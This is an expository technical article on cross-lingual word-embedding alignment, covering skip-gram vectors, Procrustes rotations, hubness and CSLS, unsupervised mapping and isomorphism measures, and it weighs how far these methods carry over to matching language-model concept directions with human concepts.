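# What cross-lingual embedding alignment teaches about mapping AI models' concepts onto human concepts

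## Word vectors, model concepts and the comparison between them

Cross-lingual embedding alignment is a method of translating words by geometry. A program reads a large body of English text and learns an embedding for each word, which is a list of numbers, or vector. Another program does the same with Spanish text, and neither has a dictionary. Researchers then take a modest list of known translations and fit one simple map, often a rotation, that moves each English vector close to its Spanish counterpart. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) fitted such a map on the 5,000 most frequent English words and tested it on the next thousand. The correct Spanish word ranked first 53% of the time and in the top five 75% of the time, with synonyms counted as errors. In later use, the method has worked well for English and Spanish, poorly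 or not at all for many distant languages, and unevenly for rare words.

Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, have since borrowed the mathematics. They use it to compare networks, carry a concept from one network into another, and match what a model represents with what people mean by a word. The translation work has a long record of failures that might guide the newer work. But applying lessons from languages to models is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on what the vectors are in each case.

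### Vectors from the company words keep

The best-known recipe for word vectors is skip-gram. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe it and make it faster; a single machine can train on more than 100 billion words in a day. The program moves through a text and, at each word, tries to predict the words within a few positions on either side. Every word has two vectors, $v$ for when it stands in the centre and $u$ for when it appears as a neighbour. The predicted probability of neighbour $c$ around word $w$ is

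$$p(c\mid w)=\frac{\exp(u_c\cdot v_w)}{\sum_{x}\exp(u_x\cdot v_w)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The inner product $u_c\cdot v_w$ grows as the two vectors point the same way, so training nudges a word's vector toward the neighbour vectors of the words that keep turning up around it. A sum over a hundred thousand words or more at every step would take too long. Negative sampling replaces it with an easier task, which is to tell the true neighbour from a handful of random words: 5 to 20 of them for a small text collection, as few as 2 for a large one.

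The program learns word vectors without being given definitions. "Cat" and "dog" both appear near "fur", "vet", "stray" and "feed", so training pulls their vectors toward the same region. In their translation paper, Mikolov and colleagues explain the closeness of "school" and "university" in the same way. Closeness reflects shared context, which is not quite the same as shared meaning, since "hot" and "cold" are opposites that appear in much the same contexts.

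*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, more exact account. It starts from a table with one entry for every pair of words, roughly $\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$, which measures how much more often words $i$ and $j$ appear together than chance would predict. Skip-gram and its relatives in effect extract the strongest patterns in this table (its top eigenvectors), and a word's coordinates are its values in those patterns, so the geometry follows from the word counts. How often two months appear together in text depends on the interval between them and hardly at all on which months they are. Karkada and colleagues derive from this symmetry that the twelve month vectors must lie on a loop, and they find this loop in actual word vectors. The loop remains even when every sentence containing two months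 is deleted, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the same reasoning to taxonomies. They use WordNet, a database that links each noun to its more general terms, and find that the co-occurrence of two nouns falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them in that network. Their theory then predicts that a strong pattern separates plants from animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and trees from flowers. The vectors match this prediction. On this account, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are close partly because words that are close in the taxonomy tend to appear near each other in text.

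If the geometry of word vectors follows from counts, and counts follow from what people write about, then two languages whose speakers write about the same things should have similar geometry. Mikolov and colleagues attribute this similarity to concepts grounded in the real world, such as a cat being smaller than a dog. Their plots of "one" to "five" and "uno" to "cinco" look alike after some rotation by hand. *Unsupervised Word Mapping Using Structural Similarities in Monolingual Embeddings* (2017) adds that this reasoning holds only if the two text collections express similar content.

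Differences between vectors also carry information. The vector for "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word, which suggests that "capital of" is a direction in the space. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) also traces this effect to co-occurrence, and notes that an analogy persists even when the corpus contains none of the word pairs that make it up. The pattern is less general than the famous examples suggest. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe vectors, which also come from co-occurrence, scored 75% on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

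### Concept directions inside a language model

A large language model also works on vectors, but it computes new ones for every text. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads and updates. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, this vector holds little beyond the token's identity at the first layer, and by the last layer it holds what the model needs to score every possible next token. A language model's vector for "bank" in a text about a river therefore differs from its vector for "bank" in a loan agreement, whereas skip-gram uses the same vector for the word in every text.

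Most work on these states assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each input as having coordinates along many learned directions, each standing for a feature of the input that helps prediction.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers find such a direction. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the model's internal states on the stories, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most. This gives a concept direction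 for each emotion, such as "desperate".

A direction found this way might accompany the emotion without affecting the model's output, so the team tested it by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's internal state and checking whether the output changes as expected. The model chose between pairs of activities, and the team converted the choices into ratings like those of chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction at the words that named an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

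The hypothesis holds for only some concepts. Lee and colleagues collect cases in which the days of the week form a circle and the numbers in an addition task form a spiral. In two models, researchers found a linear representation for the relation between country and capital but none for the relation between company and chief executive, whose words seldom occur together. The result also depends on which concept researchers test. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the internal state) could tell black from white discs with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, which showed that the internal state encoded the board and that the researchers had first described it in the wrong terms.

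Word vectors and internal states are different things, so a result about one need not hold for the other, but some results hold for both. Karkada and colleagues found the loop of months inside large language models, and Nava and Wyart found the splits between plants and animals in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. This is good evidence that word vectors and language models share some structure, although months and animals are easy cases compared with a concept such as deception.

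### How human concepts enter the comparison

Mapping model concepts onto human concepts means pairing a direction or feature in the model with a concept that people would recognise, so that the pairing also holds for examples that weren't used to set it up. Researchers have vectors for the model's concepts but not for people's, since nobody can read a vector for "desperate" out of a person's head. They use substitutes for the missing human vectors, and each substitute introduces its own distortions.

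The simplest way to compare a model's concepts with human ones is to use labels. People mark which photographs contain a wolf, and researchers look for the direction that separates the marked photographs from the unmarked ones. A shared label doesn't guarantee a shared concept. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) cites a classifier that had learned to associate "wolf" with the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Labels also cover only the concepts somebody thought to name. *Concept frustration* (2026) divides the concepts behind a task into known and unknown ones, and warns that a system restricted to the known ones may lose accuracy when the task depends strongly on the others.

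People can judge how similar things are without naming them. When psychologists ask people how similar different pairs of colours are, the answers reproduce the colour wheel, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). In the odd-one-out task, participants see three objects (a triplet) and pick the one that fits least. The THINGS database contains 4.7 million of these judgements about 1,854 objects from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). With enough triplets, an algorithm can place the objects in a space where similar ones are close together, which provides vectors for human concepts too. Models can do the same task, and researchers collected 35,000 triplet judgements from each of 77 models for *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025).

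Odd-one-out judgments are an imprecise measure of human concepts because people choose for different reasons. Given a cat, a dog and a lion, one person may exclude the lion because it isn't a pet, while another excludes the dog because it isn't a feline. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that this disagreement limits accuracy on THINGS triplets to about 68%, compared with 33% for guessing. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites earlier work in which human conceptual structure stayed consistent across cultures but that of language models changed with the task.

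Brain recordings come closer to an internal state. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) reports that fMRI scans, which track brain activity through blood flow, show geometry that can be aligned across people who receive identical stimuli. Brains are therefore candidates for the kind of alignment used on languages, though a scan gives a coarse picture of what the neurons are doing.

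Another model trained on human text can also stand in for people. Researchers often use one to name the features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a model's internal states using a few active features from a large learned set. This takes little effort, but the errors can be hard to notice. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the risk that the labelling model gives a fluent name to a statistical pattern no person would recognise as a concept, and that a model asked to judge the name approves it. The emotion directions have a mild form of this problem, because Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories that define them and the researchers read only a small sample, covering thirty of the 171 emotions.

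### The analogy term by term

Maiorca starts from the comparison that neural networks express similar functions in incompatible coordinates, just as languages express the same concept in different words.

| In word translation | In concept mapping |
|---|---|
| Two languages | Two systems: two models, or a model and people |
| A word's vector | An internal state, a concept direction, or a position in a space built from human judgements |
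| A seed dictionary of known translations | Anchor pairs: items known to correspond, such as the same word or image in both systems |
| A distant language | A system with different data, senses or goals |
| A rare word | A concept the system seldom uses |
| A lexical gap: a word with no counterpart | A concept that only one side has |

The upper rows apply almost literally to a comparison between two models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) fitted a rotation on 1,446 words shared by a text-only language model and a model that also takes images. Fitting the best rotation or reflection to anchor pairs is called Procrustes alignment. They then used the rotation to map the direction from "dog" to "elephant", which they had not used in the fitting, into the second model. When they added it to that model's internal state for a photograph of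 a dog, the model answered "elephant". They cite the translation papers as forerunners and present the result as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow more capable.

When a model's concepts are mapped onto human ones, the dictionary becomes the weak point. A bilingual speaker can confirm that "perro" means "dog", but nobody can check a match between a network's concept and a human one in that way. Rane and colleagues cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears "gavagai" as a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and everything the linguist can observe fits both. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a similar formal example, a translation between "Latin" and "English" concepts that is mathematically valid even though the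 concept with the Latin name for "one" means zero and the concept with the Latin name for "zero" means one.

The row on distance covers several kinds of difference. Alignment presupposes approximate isomorphism, meaning that the two spaces have nearly the same shape. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) lists factors that can make the shapes less similar: cultural differences, concepts that translate imperfectly, differences in linguistic structure, texts from different domains, unequal amounts of text, and too little training. The last three apply directly to neural networks, while linguistic structure has no obvious counterpart. No two languages differ in the way that a text model differs from a person with eyes and a body, so results from translation can suggest that differences in senses and goals make alignment worse, but they can't show how much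 worse.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) emphasise concepts that only humans or only machines have. They compare these to the Dutch "gezelligheid", a cosy sociability for which English has no single word, and they expect even concepts that appear to match to differ when examined closely. They therefore think a network's sentiment-like concept should get a new name, because researchers are biased toward seeing human-like things in networks and a familiar label reinforces that bias. Their argument assumes that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently. They illustrate this difference with cases such as AlphaGo's surprising 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, but do not measure how large it is.

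### Where the analogy may fail

Speakers of all human languages belong to one species and live in one world. Rane and colleagues observe that two people may picture different apples, one red and sweet, the other green and tart, and still understand each other because they have similar bodies and lives. A language model lacks this background, but it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes its agreement with humans harder to interpret. English and Spanish texts are largely separate records of a shared world, whereas a language model learned from the people whose concepts it is supposed to match. It may agree with them because it absorbed their habits of speech, which would not show that two independent learners had arrived at the same concepts.

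Networks are also far easier to examine than languages or brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that researchers can record the response of every neuron in a network to as many stimuli as they like. A word-vector program can learn only from the contexts in its corpus, so if "ocelot" occurs six times, it has six contexts to learn from. With a network, a researcher can write a thousand sentences about ocelots, record the internal state for each, and then use the result to steer the network and observe the effect. This should make anchor pairs easier to find and matches easier to check. It helps less when the concept was rare in the network's training data, because extra recordings can't make up for what the network never learned.

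Results from word translation could therefore understate how well concept mapping will work where experiments make up for missing data, and overstate it where the model and humans share neither senses nor goals. The question is which failures of word translation researchers should expect to recur in concept mapping, and which already have.

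## How a rotation between two spaces is fitted, and when it can work

Mikolov and colleagues put no restriction on their map. Let $x_i$ be the vector of the $i$-th English word in the seed dictionary and $y_i$ the vector of its Spanish translation. They looked for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

which is the total squared distance between the mapped English vectors and their Spanish partners. A matrix can rotate a space, but it can also stretch or skew it, and the two spaces don't need the same number of dimensions. On a fairly small text collection, the best results came from mapping English vectors of 800 numbers onto Spanish vectors of 200. Later researchers gave the map much less freedom, and their translations improved.

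### Why the map became a rotation

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, found that this procedure is inconsistent. Its three steps compare vectors by different measures, so a map that is best by one measure may not be best by another. Skip-gram training uses the inner product, which grows with the vectors' lengths. Fitting the map minimises squared distance. The final search for a translation uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

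Every word vector was scaled to length one during training. For unit vectors, the inner product equals the cosine and $\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$, so inner product, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance all rank pairs from closest to farthest in the same order. The mapped vectors should then have length one too. A matrix $W$ that leaves every length unchanged is orthogonal, meaning $W^\top W=I$, and acts as a rotation or a reflection.

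On an English–Spanish test with 300-dimensional vectors, this version ranked the correct translation first for 39.0% of words, against 30.4% for the free map. At 700 dimensions, the scores were 41.0% and 20.7%. A free map between two 700-dimensional spaces has 490,000 adjustable numbers, and the team fitted them on 5,400 word pairs, so the map probably fitted quirks of those pairs that don't hold for other words. This version changed both the vectors and the map, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

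Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, derived the same constraint by requiring that a vector mapped from English to Italian and back return to where it began. With a good dictionary of 5,000 pairs, the correct Italian word came first 36.9% of the time with the constraint, only slightly more than the 33.8% with a free map. They then replaced the dictionary with 47,074 strings spelled the same in both languages, such as "London" and "DNA", a list that contains many false pairs. The free map fell to 1%, while their full method reached 40%. That method also included refinements in how it picked translations, but these had added only about six points with the good dictionary, so most of the gap probably comes from the constraint, which prevents the map from stretching to fit wrong pairs.

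There is also a reason to expect a rotation. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Embedding Models Meet* that the training objective of most embedding models depends only on inner products or distances. Rotating the whole space changes neither, so training doesn't favor one orientation over another. Smith and colleagues compare the result to two accurate maps of England, drawn by cartographers without compasses, that are identical except for which way is north.

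### Solving for the best rotation

Procrustes alignment is named after the bandit of Greek myth who stretched or trimmed his victims to fit a bed, though the map itself can't stretch anything. The standard way to compute the map comes from *A generalized solution of the orthogonal procrustes problem* (Schönemann, 1966), published decades before anyone used the method on word vectors.

Put the source vectors of the anchor pairs side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, and their partners in the same order as the columns of $Y$. The quantity to minimise is $\lVert WX-Y\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $WX-Y$. Because $W$ leaves lengths unchanged, it expands to

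$$\lVert WX-Y\rVert^2=\lVert X\rVert^2+\lVert Y\rVert^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(WXY^\top)$$

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first two terms don't involve $W$. The best $W$ therefore maximises the trace, which equals the sum of the inner products between each mapped source vector and its partner.

The next step uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as an orthogonal matrix, times a diagonal matrix with no negative entries, times another orthogonal matrix. Applied here, it gives $YX^\top=USV^\top$. Substituting this and moving $U^\top$ to the front, which leaves a trace unchanged, gives

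$$\mathrm{tr}(WXY^\top)=\mathrm{tr}(WVSU^\top)=\mathrm{tr}(S\,U^\top WV)=\sum_i s_i z_{ii}$$

where $s_i$ are the diagonal entries of $S$ and $z_{ii}$ those of $Z=U^\top WV$. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so no entry of $Z$ can exceed 1. The sum reaches its maximum when every $z_{ii}$ equals 1, which makes $Z$ the identity matrix. Solving $U^\top WV=I$ for $W$ gives the answer:

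$$W=UV^\top$$

The calculation needs no trial and error. It also takes little compute, because for 300-dimensional vectors $YX^\top$ is a 300-by-300 table no matter how many anchor pairs are used.

### Four words in a plane

In two dimensions, a single angle describes a unit vector. Suppose three source words lie at 0, 30 and 180 degrees and their translations at 90, 120 and 270. A rotation of 90 degrees carries each word exactly onto its translation. The word at 30 degrees is needed to rule out a reflection, which would fit the other two equally well because they lie on a single line. Likewise, in 300 dimensions, the anchor pairs have to spread across the whole space to determine the map.

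A fourth pair, at 60 degrees in the source and 200 in the target, would need a turn of 140 degrees. The Procrustes solution for all four pairs is a turn of about 101.9 degrees.

| Source | Target | Miss after a 90° turn | Miss after a 101.9° turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° | 0° | 11.9° |
| 30° | 120° | 0° | 11.9° |
| 180° | 270° | 0° | 11.9° |
| 60° | 200° | 50° | 38.1° |

For these pairs,

$$YX^\top\approx\begin{pmatrix}-0.90&-1.06\\2.58&0.14\end{pmatrix}$$

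and its singular values are about 2.78 and 0.94. They add up to 3.72, the sum of the four cosines after the best turn; a perfect fit would give 4.

One discordant pair has thus made three good pairs fit less well, and it still fits worst. The calculation can't show whether the dictionary entry is wrong or the two words are true translations that people use differently. Mikolov and colleagues examined English-Czech dictionary entries that disagreed strongly with their map. For "said", for example, the dictionary gave a Czech word meaning "listed", while the map gave the usual Czech verb. By their informal count, though, the dictionary was at least as accurate in about 85% of such cases, so a large miss was more often due to an error in the map than in the dictionary.

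### The condition for an exact fit

The cosines show the problem with the fourth pair before any rotation is fitted. The source word at 60 degrees has cosines of 0.50, 0.87 and −0.50 with the other three source words. Its translation has cosines of −0.34, 0.17 and 0.34 with the other three translations. Rotating the plane changes none of these cosines, so no rotation can make the two sets match.

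The table of all inner products within one space is its Gram matrix, $X^\top X$ for the source and $Y^\top Y$ for the target. If an orthogonal $W$ fits exactly, so that $Y=WX$, then

$$Y^\top Y=X^\top W^\top WX=X^\top X$$

and the two tables are identical. The converse holds as well: if the tables are identical, some orthogonal map fits exactly. An exact orthogonal map therefore exists if, and only if, the two Gram matrices agree.

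For real languages they never agree completely, and what matters is how much disagreement a rotation can tolerate. Maystre and colleagues prove a bound. If $\delta$ is the root-mean-square difference between corresponding entries of the two tables, and the vectors have $D$ dimensions, then the best orthogonal map over $N$ pairs satisfies

$$\frac1N\sum_i\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2\le\sqrt{2D}\,\delta$$

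For unit vectors in 300 dimensions, a typical difference of 0.01 guarantees an average cosine of at least 0.88 between mapped words and their partners. A typical difference of 0.08 guarantees almost nothing, because the bound then permits an error of about the squared distance between two perpendicular vectors. Maystre and colleagues give a case that reaches the bound exactly, so it can't be tightened in general, but the error in ordinary cases can be much smaller. In the four-word example, the bound permits an average squared error of 0.97, while the actual error is 0.14. The bound also applies only to the average, so a few words can land far from their partners even when the average error is small.

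The condition comes close to holding when two models learn from nearly the same data. Maystre and colleagues trained a film recommender from scratch on overlapping six-month windows of ratings and used a Procrustes map to align each new version with an old one. This worked better for finding similar films across versions than an unconstrained linear map or any of three methods that altered the training itself. Aligning two languages is harder. In one set of Japanese vectors, the word for "cat" is among the nearest neighbours of the word for "girl", while in English "cat" and "girl" are not close. When a rotation fails despite good anchor pairs, the Gram matrices disagree somewhere, and explaining the failure requires finding where and how. Researchers have devised several measures of isomorphism, each of which summarizes the disagreement as one number.

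### Lengths and averages

Some differences between the two spaces have nothing to do with meaning, and simple arithmetic can remove them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?* that an orthogonal map can't change a vector's length, so it can match a word exactly to its translation only if their vectors have equal lengths. A map that matches every pair also carries the average of all source vectors onto the average of all target vectors, so the two averages must have equal lengths too.

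Before fitting the rotation, researchers usually scale every vector to length one and centre the space by subtracting the average vector from every vector. Each step partly undoes the other, because centring changes the lengths and rescaling shifts the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore alternate the two until every vector has length one and the average is zero. With raw vectors, a Procrustes map from English to Japanese ranked the right word first for 1.7% of test words. One round of centring and scaling raised this to 12.3%, and five rounds of their procedure raised it to 44.3%. English–Spanish accuracy barely changed, from 81.4% to 81.5%.

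Much of the problem was where the English and Japanese vectors were centred and how long they were, but a researcher who saw only the 1.7% could easily have concluded that the two sets share no usable structure. The same mistake is possible with two neural networks, since the argument about lengths and averages is geometric and holds for any vectors. Meeting the two conditions doesn't guarantee a good fit. Zhang and colleagues note that sending half the vocabulary to a single point and the other half to the opposite point would satisfy both conditions but destroy all the information. They checked that, after their procedure, English vectors matched human ratings of word similarity about as well as before.

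Abioye and Ge (2025), in *Edeflip*, found that whether better data improves translation can depend on normalising the vectors, which means centring and scaling them. They mapped English onto two sets of vectors for Yoruba, a West African language. One set was trained on Wikipedia text that lacked many of the accents that distinguish Yoruba words, and the other on carefully edited text. Without normalisation, the top-ranked translation was correct for 6.9% of words with the edited-text vectors and 10.6% with the Wikipedia vectors. With normalisation, the figures were 19.4% and 12.4%. The test had only about 160 words, so the smaller gap amounts to about six words.

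### From a mapped vector to a word

A fitted map produces a point $Wx$ in the target space, and the program must then choose a word. The simplest rule is to take the nearest neighbour, the target word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with $Wx$. Researchers measure precision at $k$, or P@k, the share of test words for which a correct translation is among the $k$ nearest candidates. *Word translation without parallel data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) reports a P@1 of 66.2%, a P@5 of 80.4% and a P@10 of 83.4% when searching 200,000 Italian words for the translations of 1,500 English ones.

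A random guess among 200,000 words would almost never be right, so even a P@1 of 10% is strong evidence of shared structure, though a dictionary with that accuracy would be useless. The score depends not only on the map but also on the number of candidate words and the reference dictionary. Mikolov and colleagues scored 24% from Vietnamese to English but only 10% in the other direction, and attributed part of the difference to the many synonyms among the Vietnamese candidates.

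Retrieval always returns some word, because one candidate is always nearest. When Abioye and Ge looked up "sea" with their unnormalised map into the better Yoruba vectors, the top candidates included words for "old age" and "the only one". The output doesn't distinguish such failures from correct translations. Skipping any word whose mapped vector has no close neighbour is a partial safeguard. When Mikolov and colleagues required a cosine of at least 0.6, their English–Spanish map gave translations for 54% of the test words, down from 92.5% without the threshold, and P@1 rose from 53% to 71%. At 0.7 it gave translations for only 17% of the words, and 78% of those were right, so a close neighbour can still be wrong. Nearest-neighbour retrieval has the same weakness when applied to AI models, because a model feature with no human counterpart will still have a nearest human label.

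Nearest-neighbour search has a second defect, called hubness. In high-dimensional spaces, similarities cluster around the same value, and a few vectors become near neighbours of a great many others. Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, measured how much mapping worsens this. Using 1,500 English test words, they counted how often each Italian word appeared among the 20 nearest neighbours of a test item. No word appeared more than 11 times when they searched from the true Italian translations, but the worst hubs appeared 40 times or more when they searched from the mapped English vectors.

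Many of the hubs were stray strings, such as "blockmonthoff" and "04.02.05". The date "11/09/2002" came out as the translation of "backwardness", and in a larger test it was among the 20 nearest neighbours of 110 English words. Hubs tend to lie close to the average of the test vectors, which gives them a small advantage with every query. Dinu and colleagues instead ranked the mapped English words by their similarity to each Italian candidate, then chose the candidate for which the query word ranked highest. This method correctly translated "backwardness" as "arretratezza" and raised overall P@1 from 30.3% to 37.7%.

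The direction of the map also matters when the map is not constrained to be orthogonal. *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) proves, for a simple model of the data, that mapping the candidates into the query space produces fewer hubs than the usual approach of mapping the queries into the candidate space. With an orthogonal map, both directions have the same best fit because $\lVert WX-Y\rVert=\lVert X-W^\top Y\rVert$, but hubs still occur.

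Conneau and colleagues introduced the correction that has become standard, cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS:

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(Wx,y)=2\cos(Wx,y)-r_T(Wx)-r_S(y)$$

Here $r_T(Wx)$ is the average cosine between the mapped query and its 10 nearest target words, and $r_S(y)$ is the average cosine between the candidate and its 10 nearest mapped source words. A hub is close to many source words, so its $r_S$ is high and more is subtracted from its score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a query has a cosine of 0.50 with a hub and 0.45 with the right word, and that their $r_S$ values are 0.48 and 0.35. We can leave out $r_T$ because it is the same for every candidate of a given query. The hub then scores $1.00-0.48=0.52$, and the right word ranks above it with $0.90-0.35=0.55$.

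With a Procrustes map fitted on 5,000 source words, CSLS raised P@1 from 77.4% to 81.4% for English–Spanish and from 22.1% to 29.3% for English–Esperanto. *A Survey Of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models* (2017) reports that most researchers use it instead of plain cosine similarity. However, CSLS reintroduces the kind of mismatch that Xing and colleagues had removed, because the map is fitted to minimise squared distance while the search maximises the CSLS score. *Loss in Translation* removes the mismatch by fitting the map to the CSLS score directly. When Zhang and colleagues tested a map of this kind without the orthogonal constraint, it beat Procrustes on well-normalised vectors, by 83.9% to 81.5% for Spanish and 56.3% to 44.3% for Japanese. On raw Spanish vectors it scored only 50.5%, far below Procrustes.

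### Starting from few pairs, or from none

A map can be used to enlarge the dictionary it was fitted to. *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) describes a program that fits the best orthogonal map to the current dictionary, translates the vocabulary with that map, takes the translations as a new dictionary and fits again, until the result stops changing. In the team's earlier work, 25 word pairs were enough to match methods that started with thousands. However, each round only improves the agreement between the map and the program's own translations, with no outside check, so after a bad start the program settles on a wrong answer.

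The choice of words for each round therefore matters a lot. Conneau and colleagues use only frequent words, because a rare word's vector gets fewer training updates and the word's contexts are more likely to differ between the two text collections. They also keep only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each word is the other's best match by CSLS. This leaves a much smaller dictionary with fewer errors. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (2019) adds a filter that removes hubs in every round, which gives a small gain.

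Conneau and colleagues went further and used no seed dictionary. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish mapped English vectors from real vectors of the other language, while adjusting $W$ to make the discriminator fail. If it can no longer distinguish the two sets of vectors, the sets must roughly coincide, and the researchers hoped that translations would then coincide too. A small correction after each step kept $W$ close to orthogonal, and they gave the discriminator only the 50,000 most frequent words. To choose among training runs without a dictionary, they computed the average cosine between the 10,000 most frequent words and their supposed translations, which tracked true accuracy well.

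For English–Spanish, this initial adversarial map reached a P@1 of 75.7% with CSLS. Procrustes refinement raised it to 81.7%, slightly above the 81.4% of a map fitted on a real dictionary. For English–Chinese, the refined map reached 32.5%, ten percentage points below the map fitted on a dictionary.

Artetxe and colleagues then ran the published code ten times on each of several language pairs, with vectors trained mostly on text from outside Wikipedia, and counted a run as successful if its accuracy passed 5%. It succeeded nine times for English–German, six for English–Spanish, three for English–Italian and never for English–Finnish. Their own method starts from the Gram matrix. If two spaces had exactly the same shape, their Gram matrices would be identical except for the order of the words, and finding the right order would give the dictionary. Trying every order is impossible, so they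 sort each word's list of similarities from highest to lowest and match words whose sorted lists look alike. For example, the list for "two" is more like the list for the Italian "due" ("two") than the list for "cane" ("dog").

This step produces a dictionary that is only 0.52% correct for English–Italian. That is still far better than chance and good enough to start a more careful version of the loop, which at first discards most of the similarities at random so that the search can escape poor solutions. All ten runs succeeded for every language pair, with an average accuracy of 48% for Italian and 33% for Finnish.

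Even this method needs Gram matrices that roughly agree, and their agreement depends on the training text as well as the languages. When Conneau and colleagues switched from a collection of mainly web pages to Wikipedia, the P@1 of their English–Italian map fitted with a dictionary rose from 44.9% to 63.7%. A newer program for training the vectors accounted for only about two of those 18.8 points. They attribute the rest to Wikipedia, whose English and Italian editions probably have similar co-occurrence patterns.

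## Why distant languages align badly

A map from English to Finnish may translate almost nothing because the two spaces differ so much in shape that no rotation could match them, or because a good rotation exists but the program failed to find it. Either failure produces a P@1 near zero. Researchers disputed for several years whether distant languages align badly because the languages differ or because some have too little text, and part of the dispute came from confusing these two failures.

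### Three measures of shape

A measure of isomorphism compares the shapes of two embedding spaces before anyone fits a map between them. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) built a graph of each space by linking words to their nearest neighbours. If two spaces had the same shape, a set of English words would have the same links as their translations. Of ten random samples of frequent English nouns, only one had the same graph as its Spanish translations.

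Since even English and Spanish usually fail this test, the team also defined a graded measure. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 wherever two words are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be a diagonal table of how many links each word has. The matrix $L=D-A$ is the graph's Laplacian. Its eigenvalues summarise how the graph hangs together, and they stay the same if the words are listed in another order. Laplacian eigenvalue similarity compares the largest eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of one graph with the largest eigenvalues $\mu_i$ of the other:

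$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\lambda_i-\mu_i)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of largest eigenvalues needed to reach 90% of the total, for whichever graph needs fewer. Four words linked in a chain have the eigenvalues 3.41, 2, 0.59 and 0. If one word is instead linked to each of the other three, the eigenvalues are 4, 1, 1 and 0. The chain needs two eigenvalues to reach 90% and the second graph needs three, so $k=2$ and $\Delta=(3.41-4)^2+(2-1)^2\approx1.34$. Despite the word "similarity", a larger $\Delta$ means the graphs are less similar. A value of zero doesn't prove that the graphs have the same shape, because different graphs can have the same eigenvalues.

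*Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* uses the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, which looks at the worst case:

$$\mathcal{H}(X,Y)=\max\Big\{\sup_{x}\inf_{y}d(x,y),\ \sup_{y}\inf_{x}d(x,y)\Big\},\qquad \mathcal{GH}(X,Y)=\inf_{f,g}\mathcal{H}(f(X),g(Y))$$

The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point in either space to its nearest neighbour in the other. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is the smallest Hausdorff distance possible when $f$ and $g$ may be any rotations or other moves that preserve distances. Computing it exactly for thousands of words is not feasible, so researchers compute a lower bound, the bottleneck distance. They imagine a ball growing around each word and record the radii at which separate clusters merge. They then pair up the two languages' radii so that the largest difference within any pair is as small as possible,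 and take that difference. For the 5,000 most frequent words, the result was 0.17 for English–French, 0.44 for English–Russian, 0.50 for English–Hindi and 0.92 for English–Korean.

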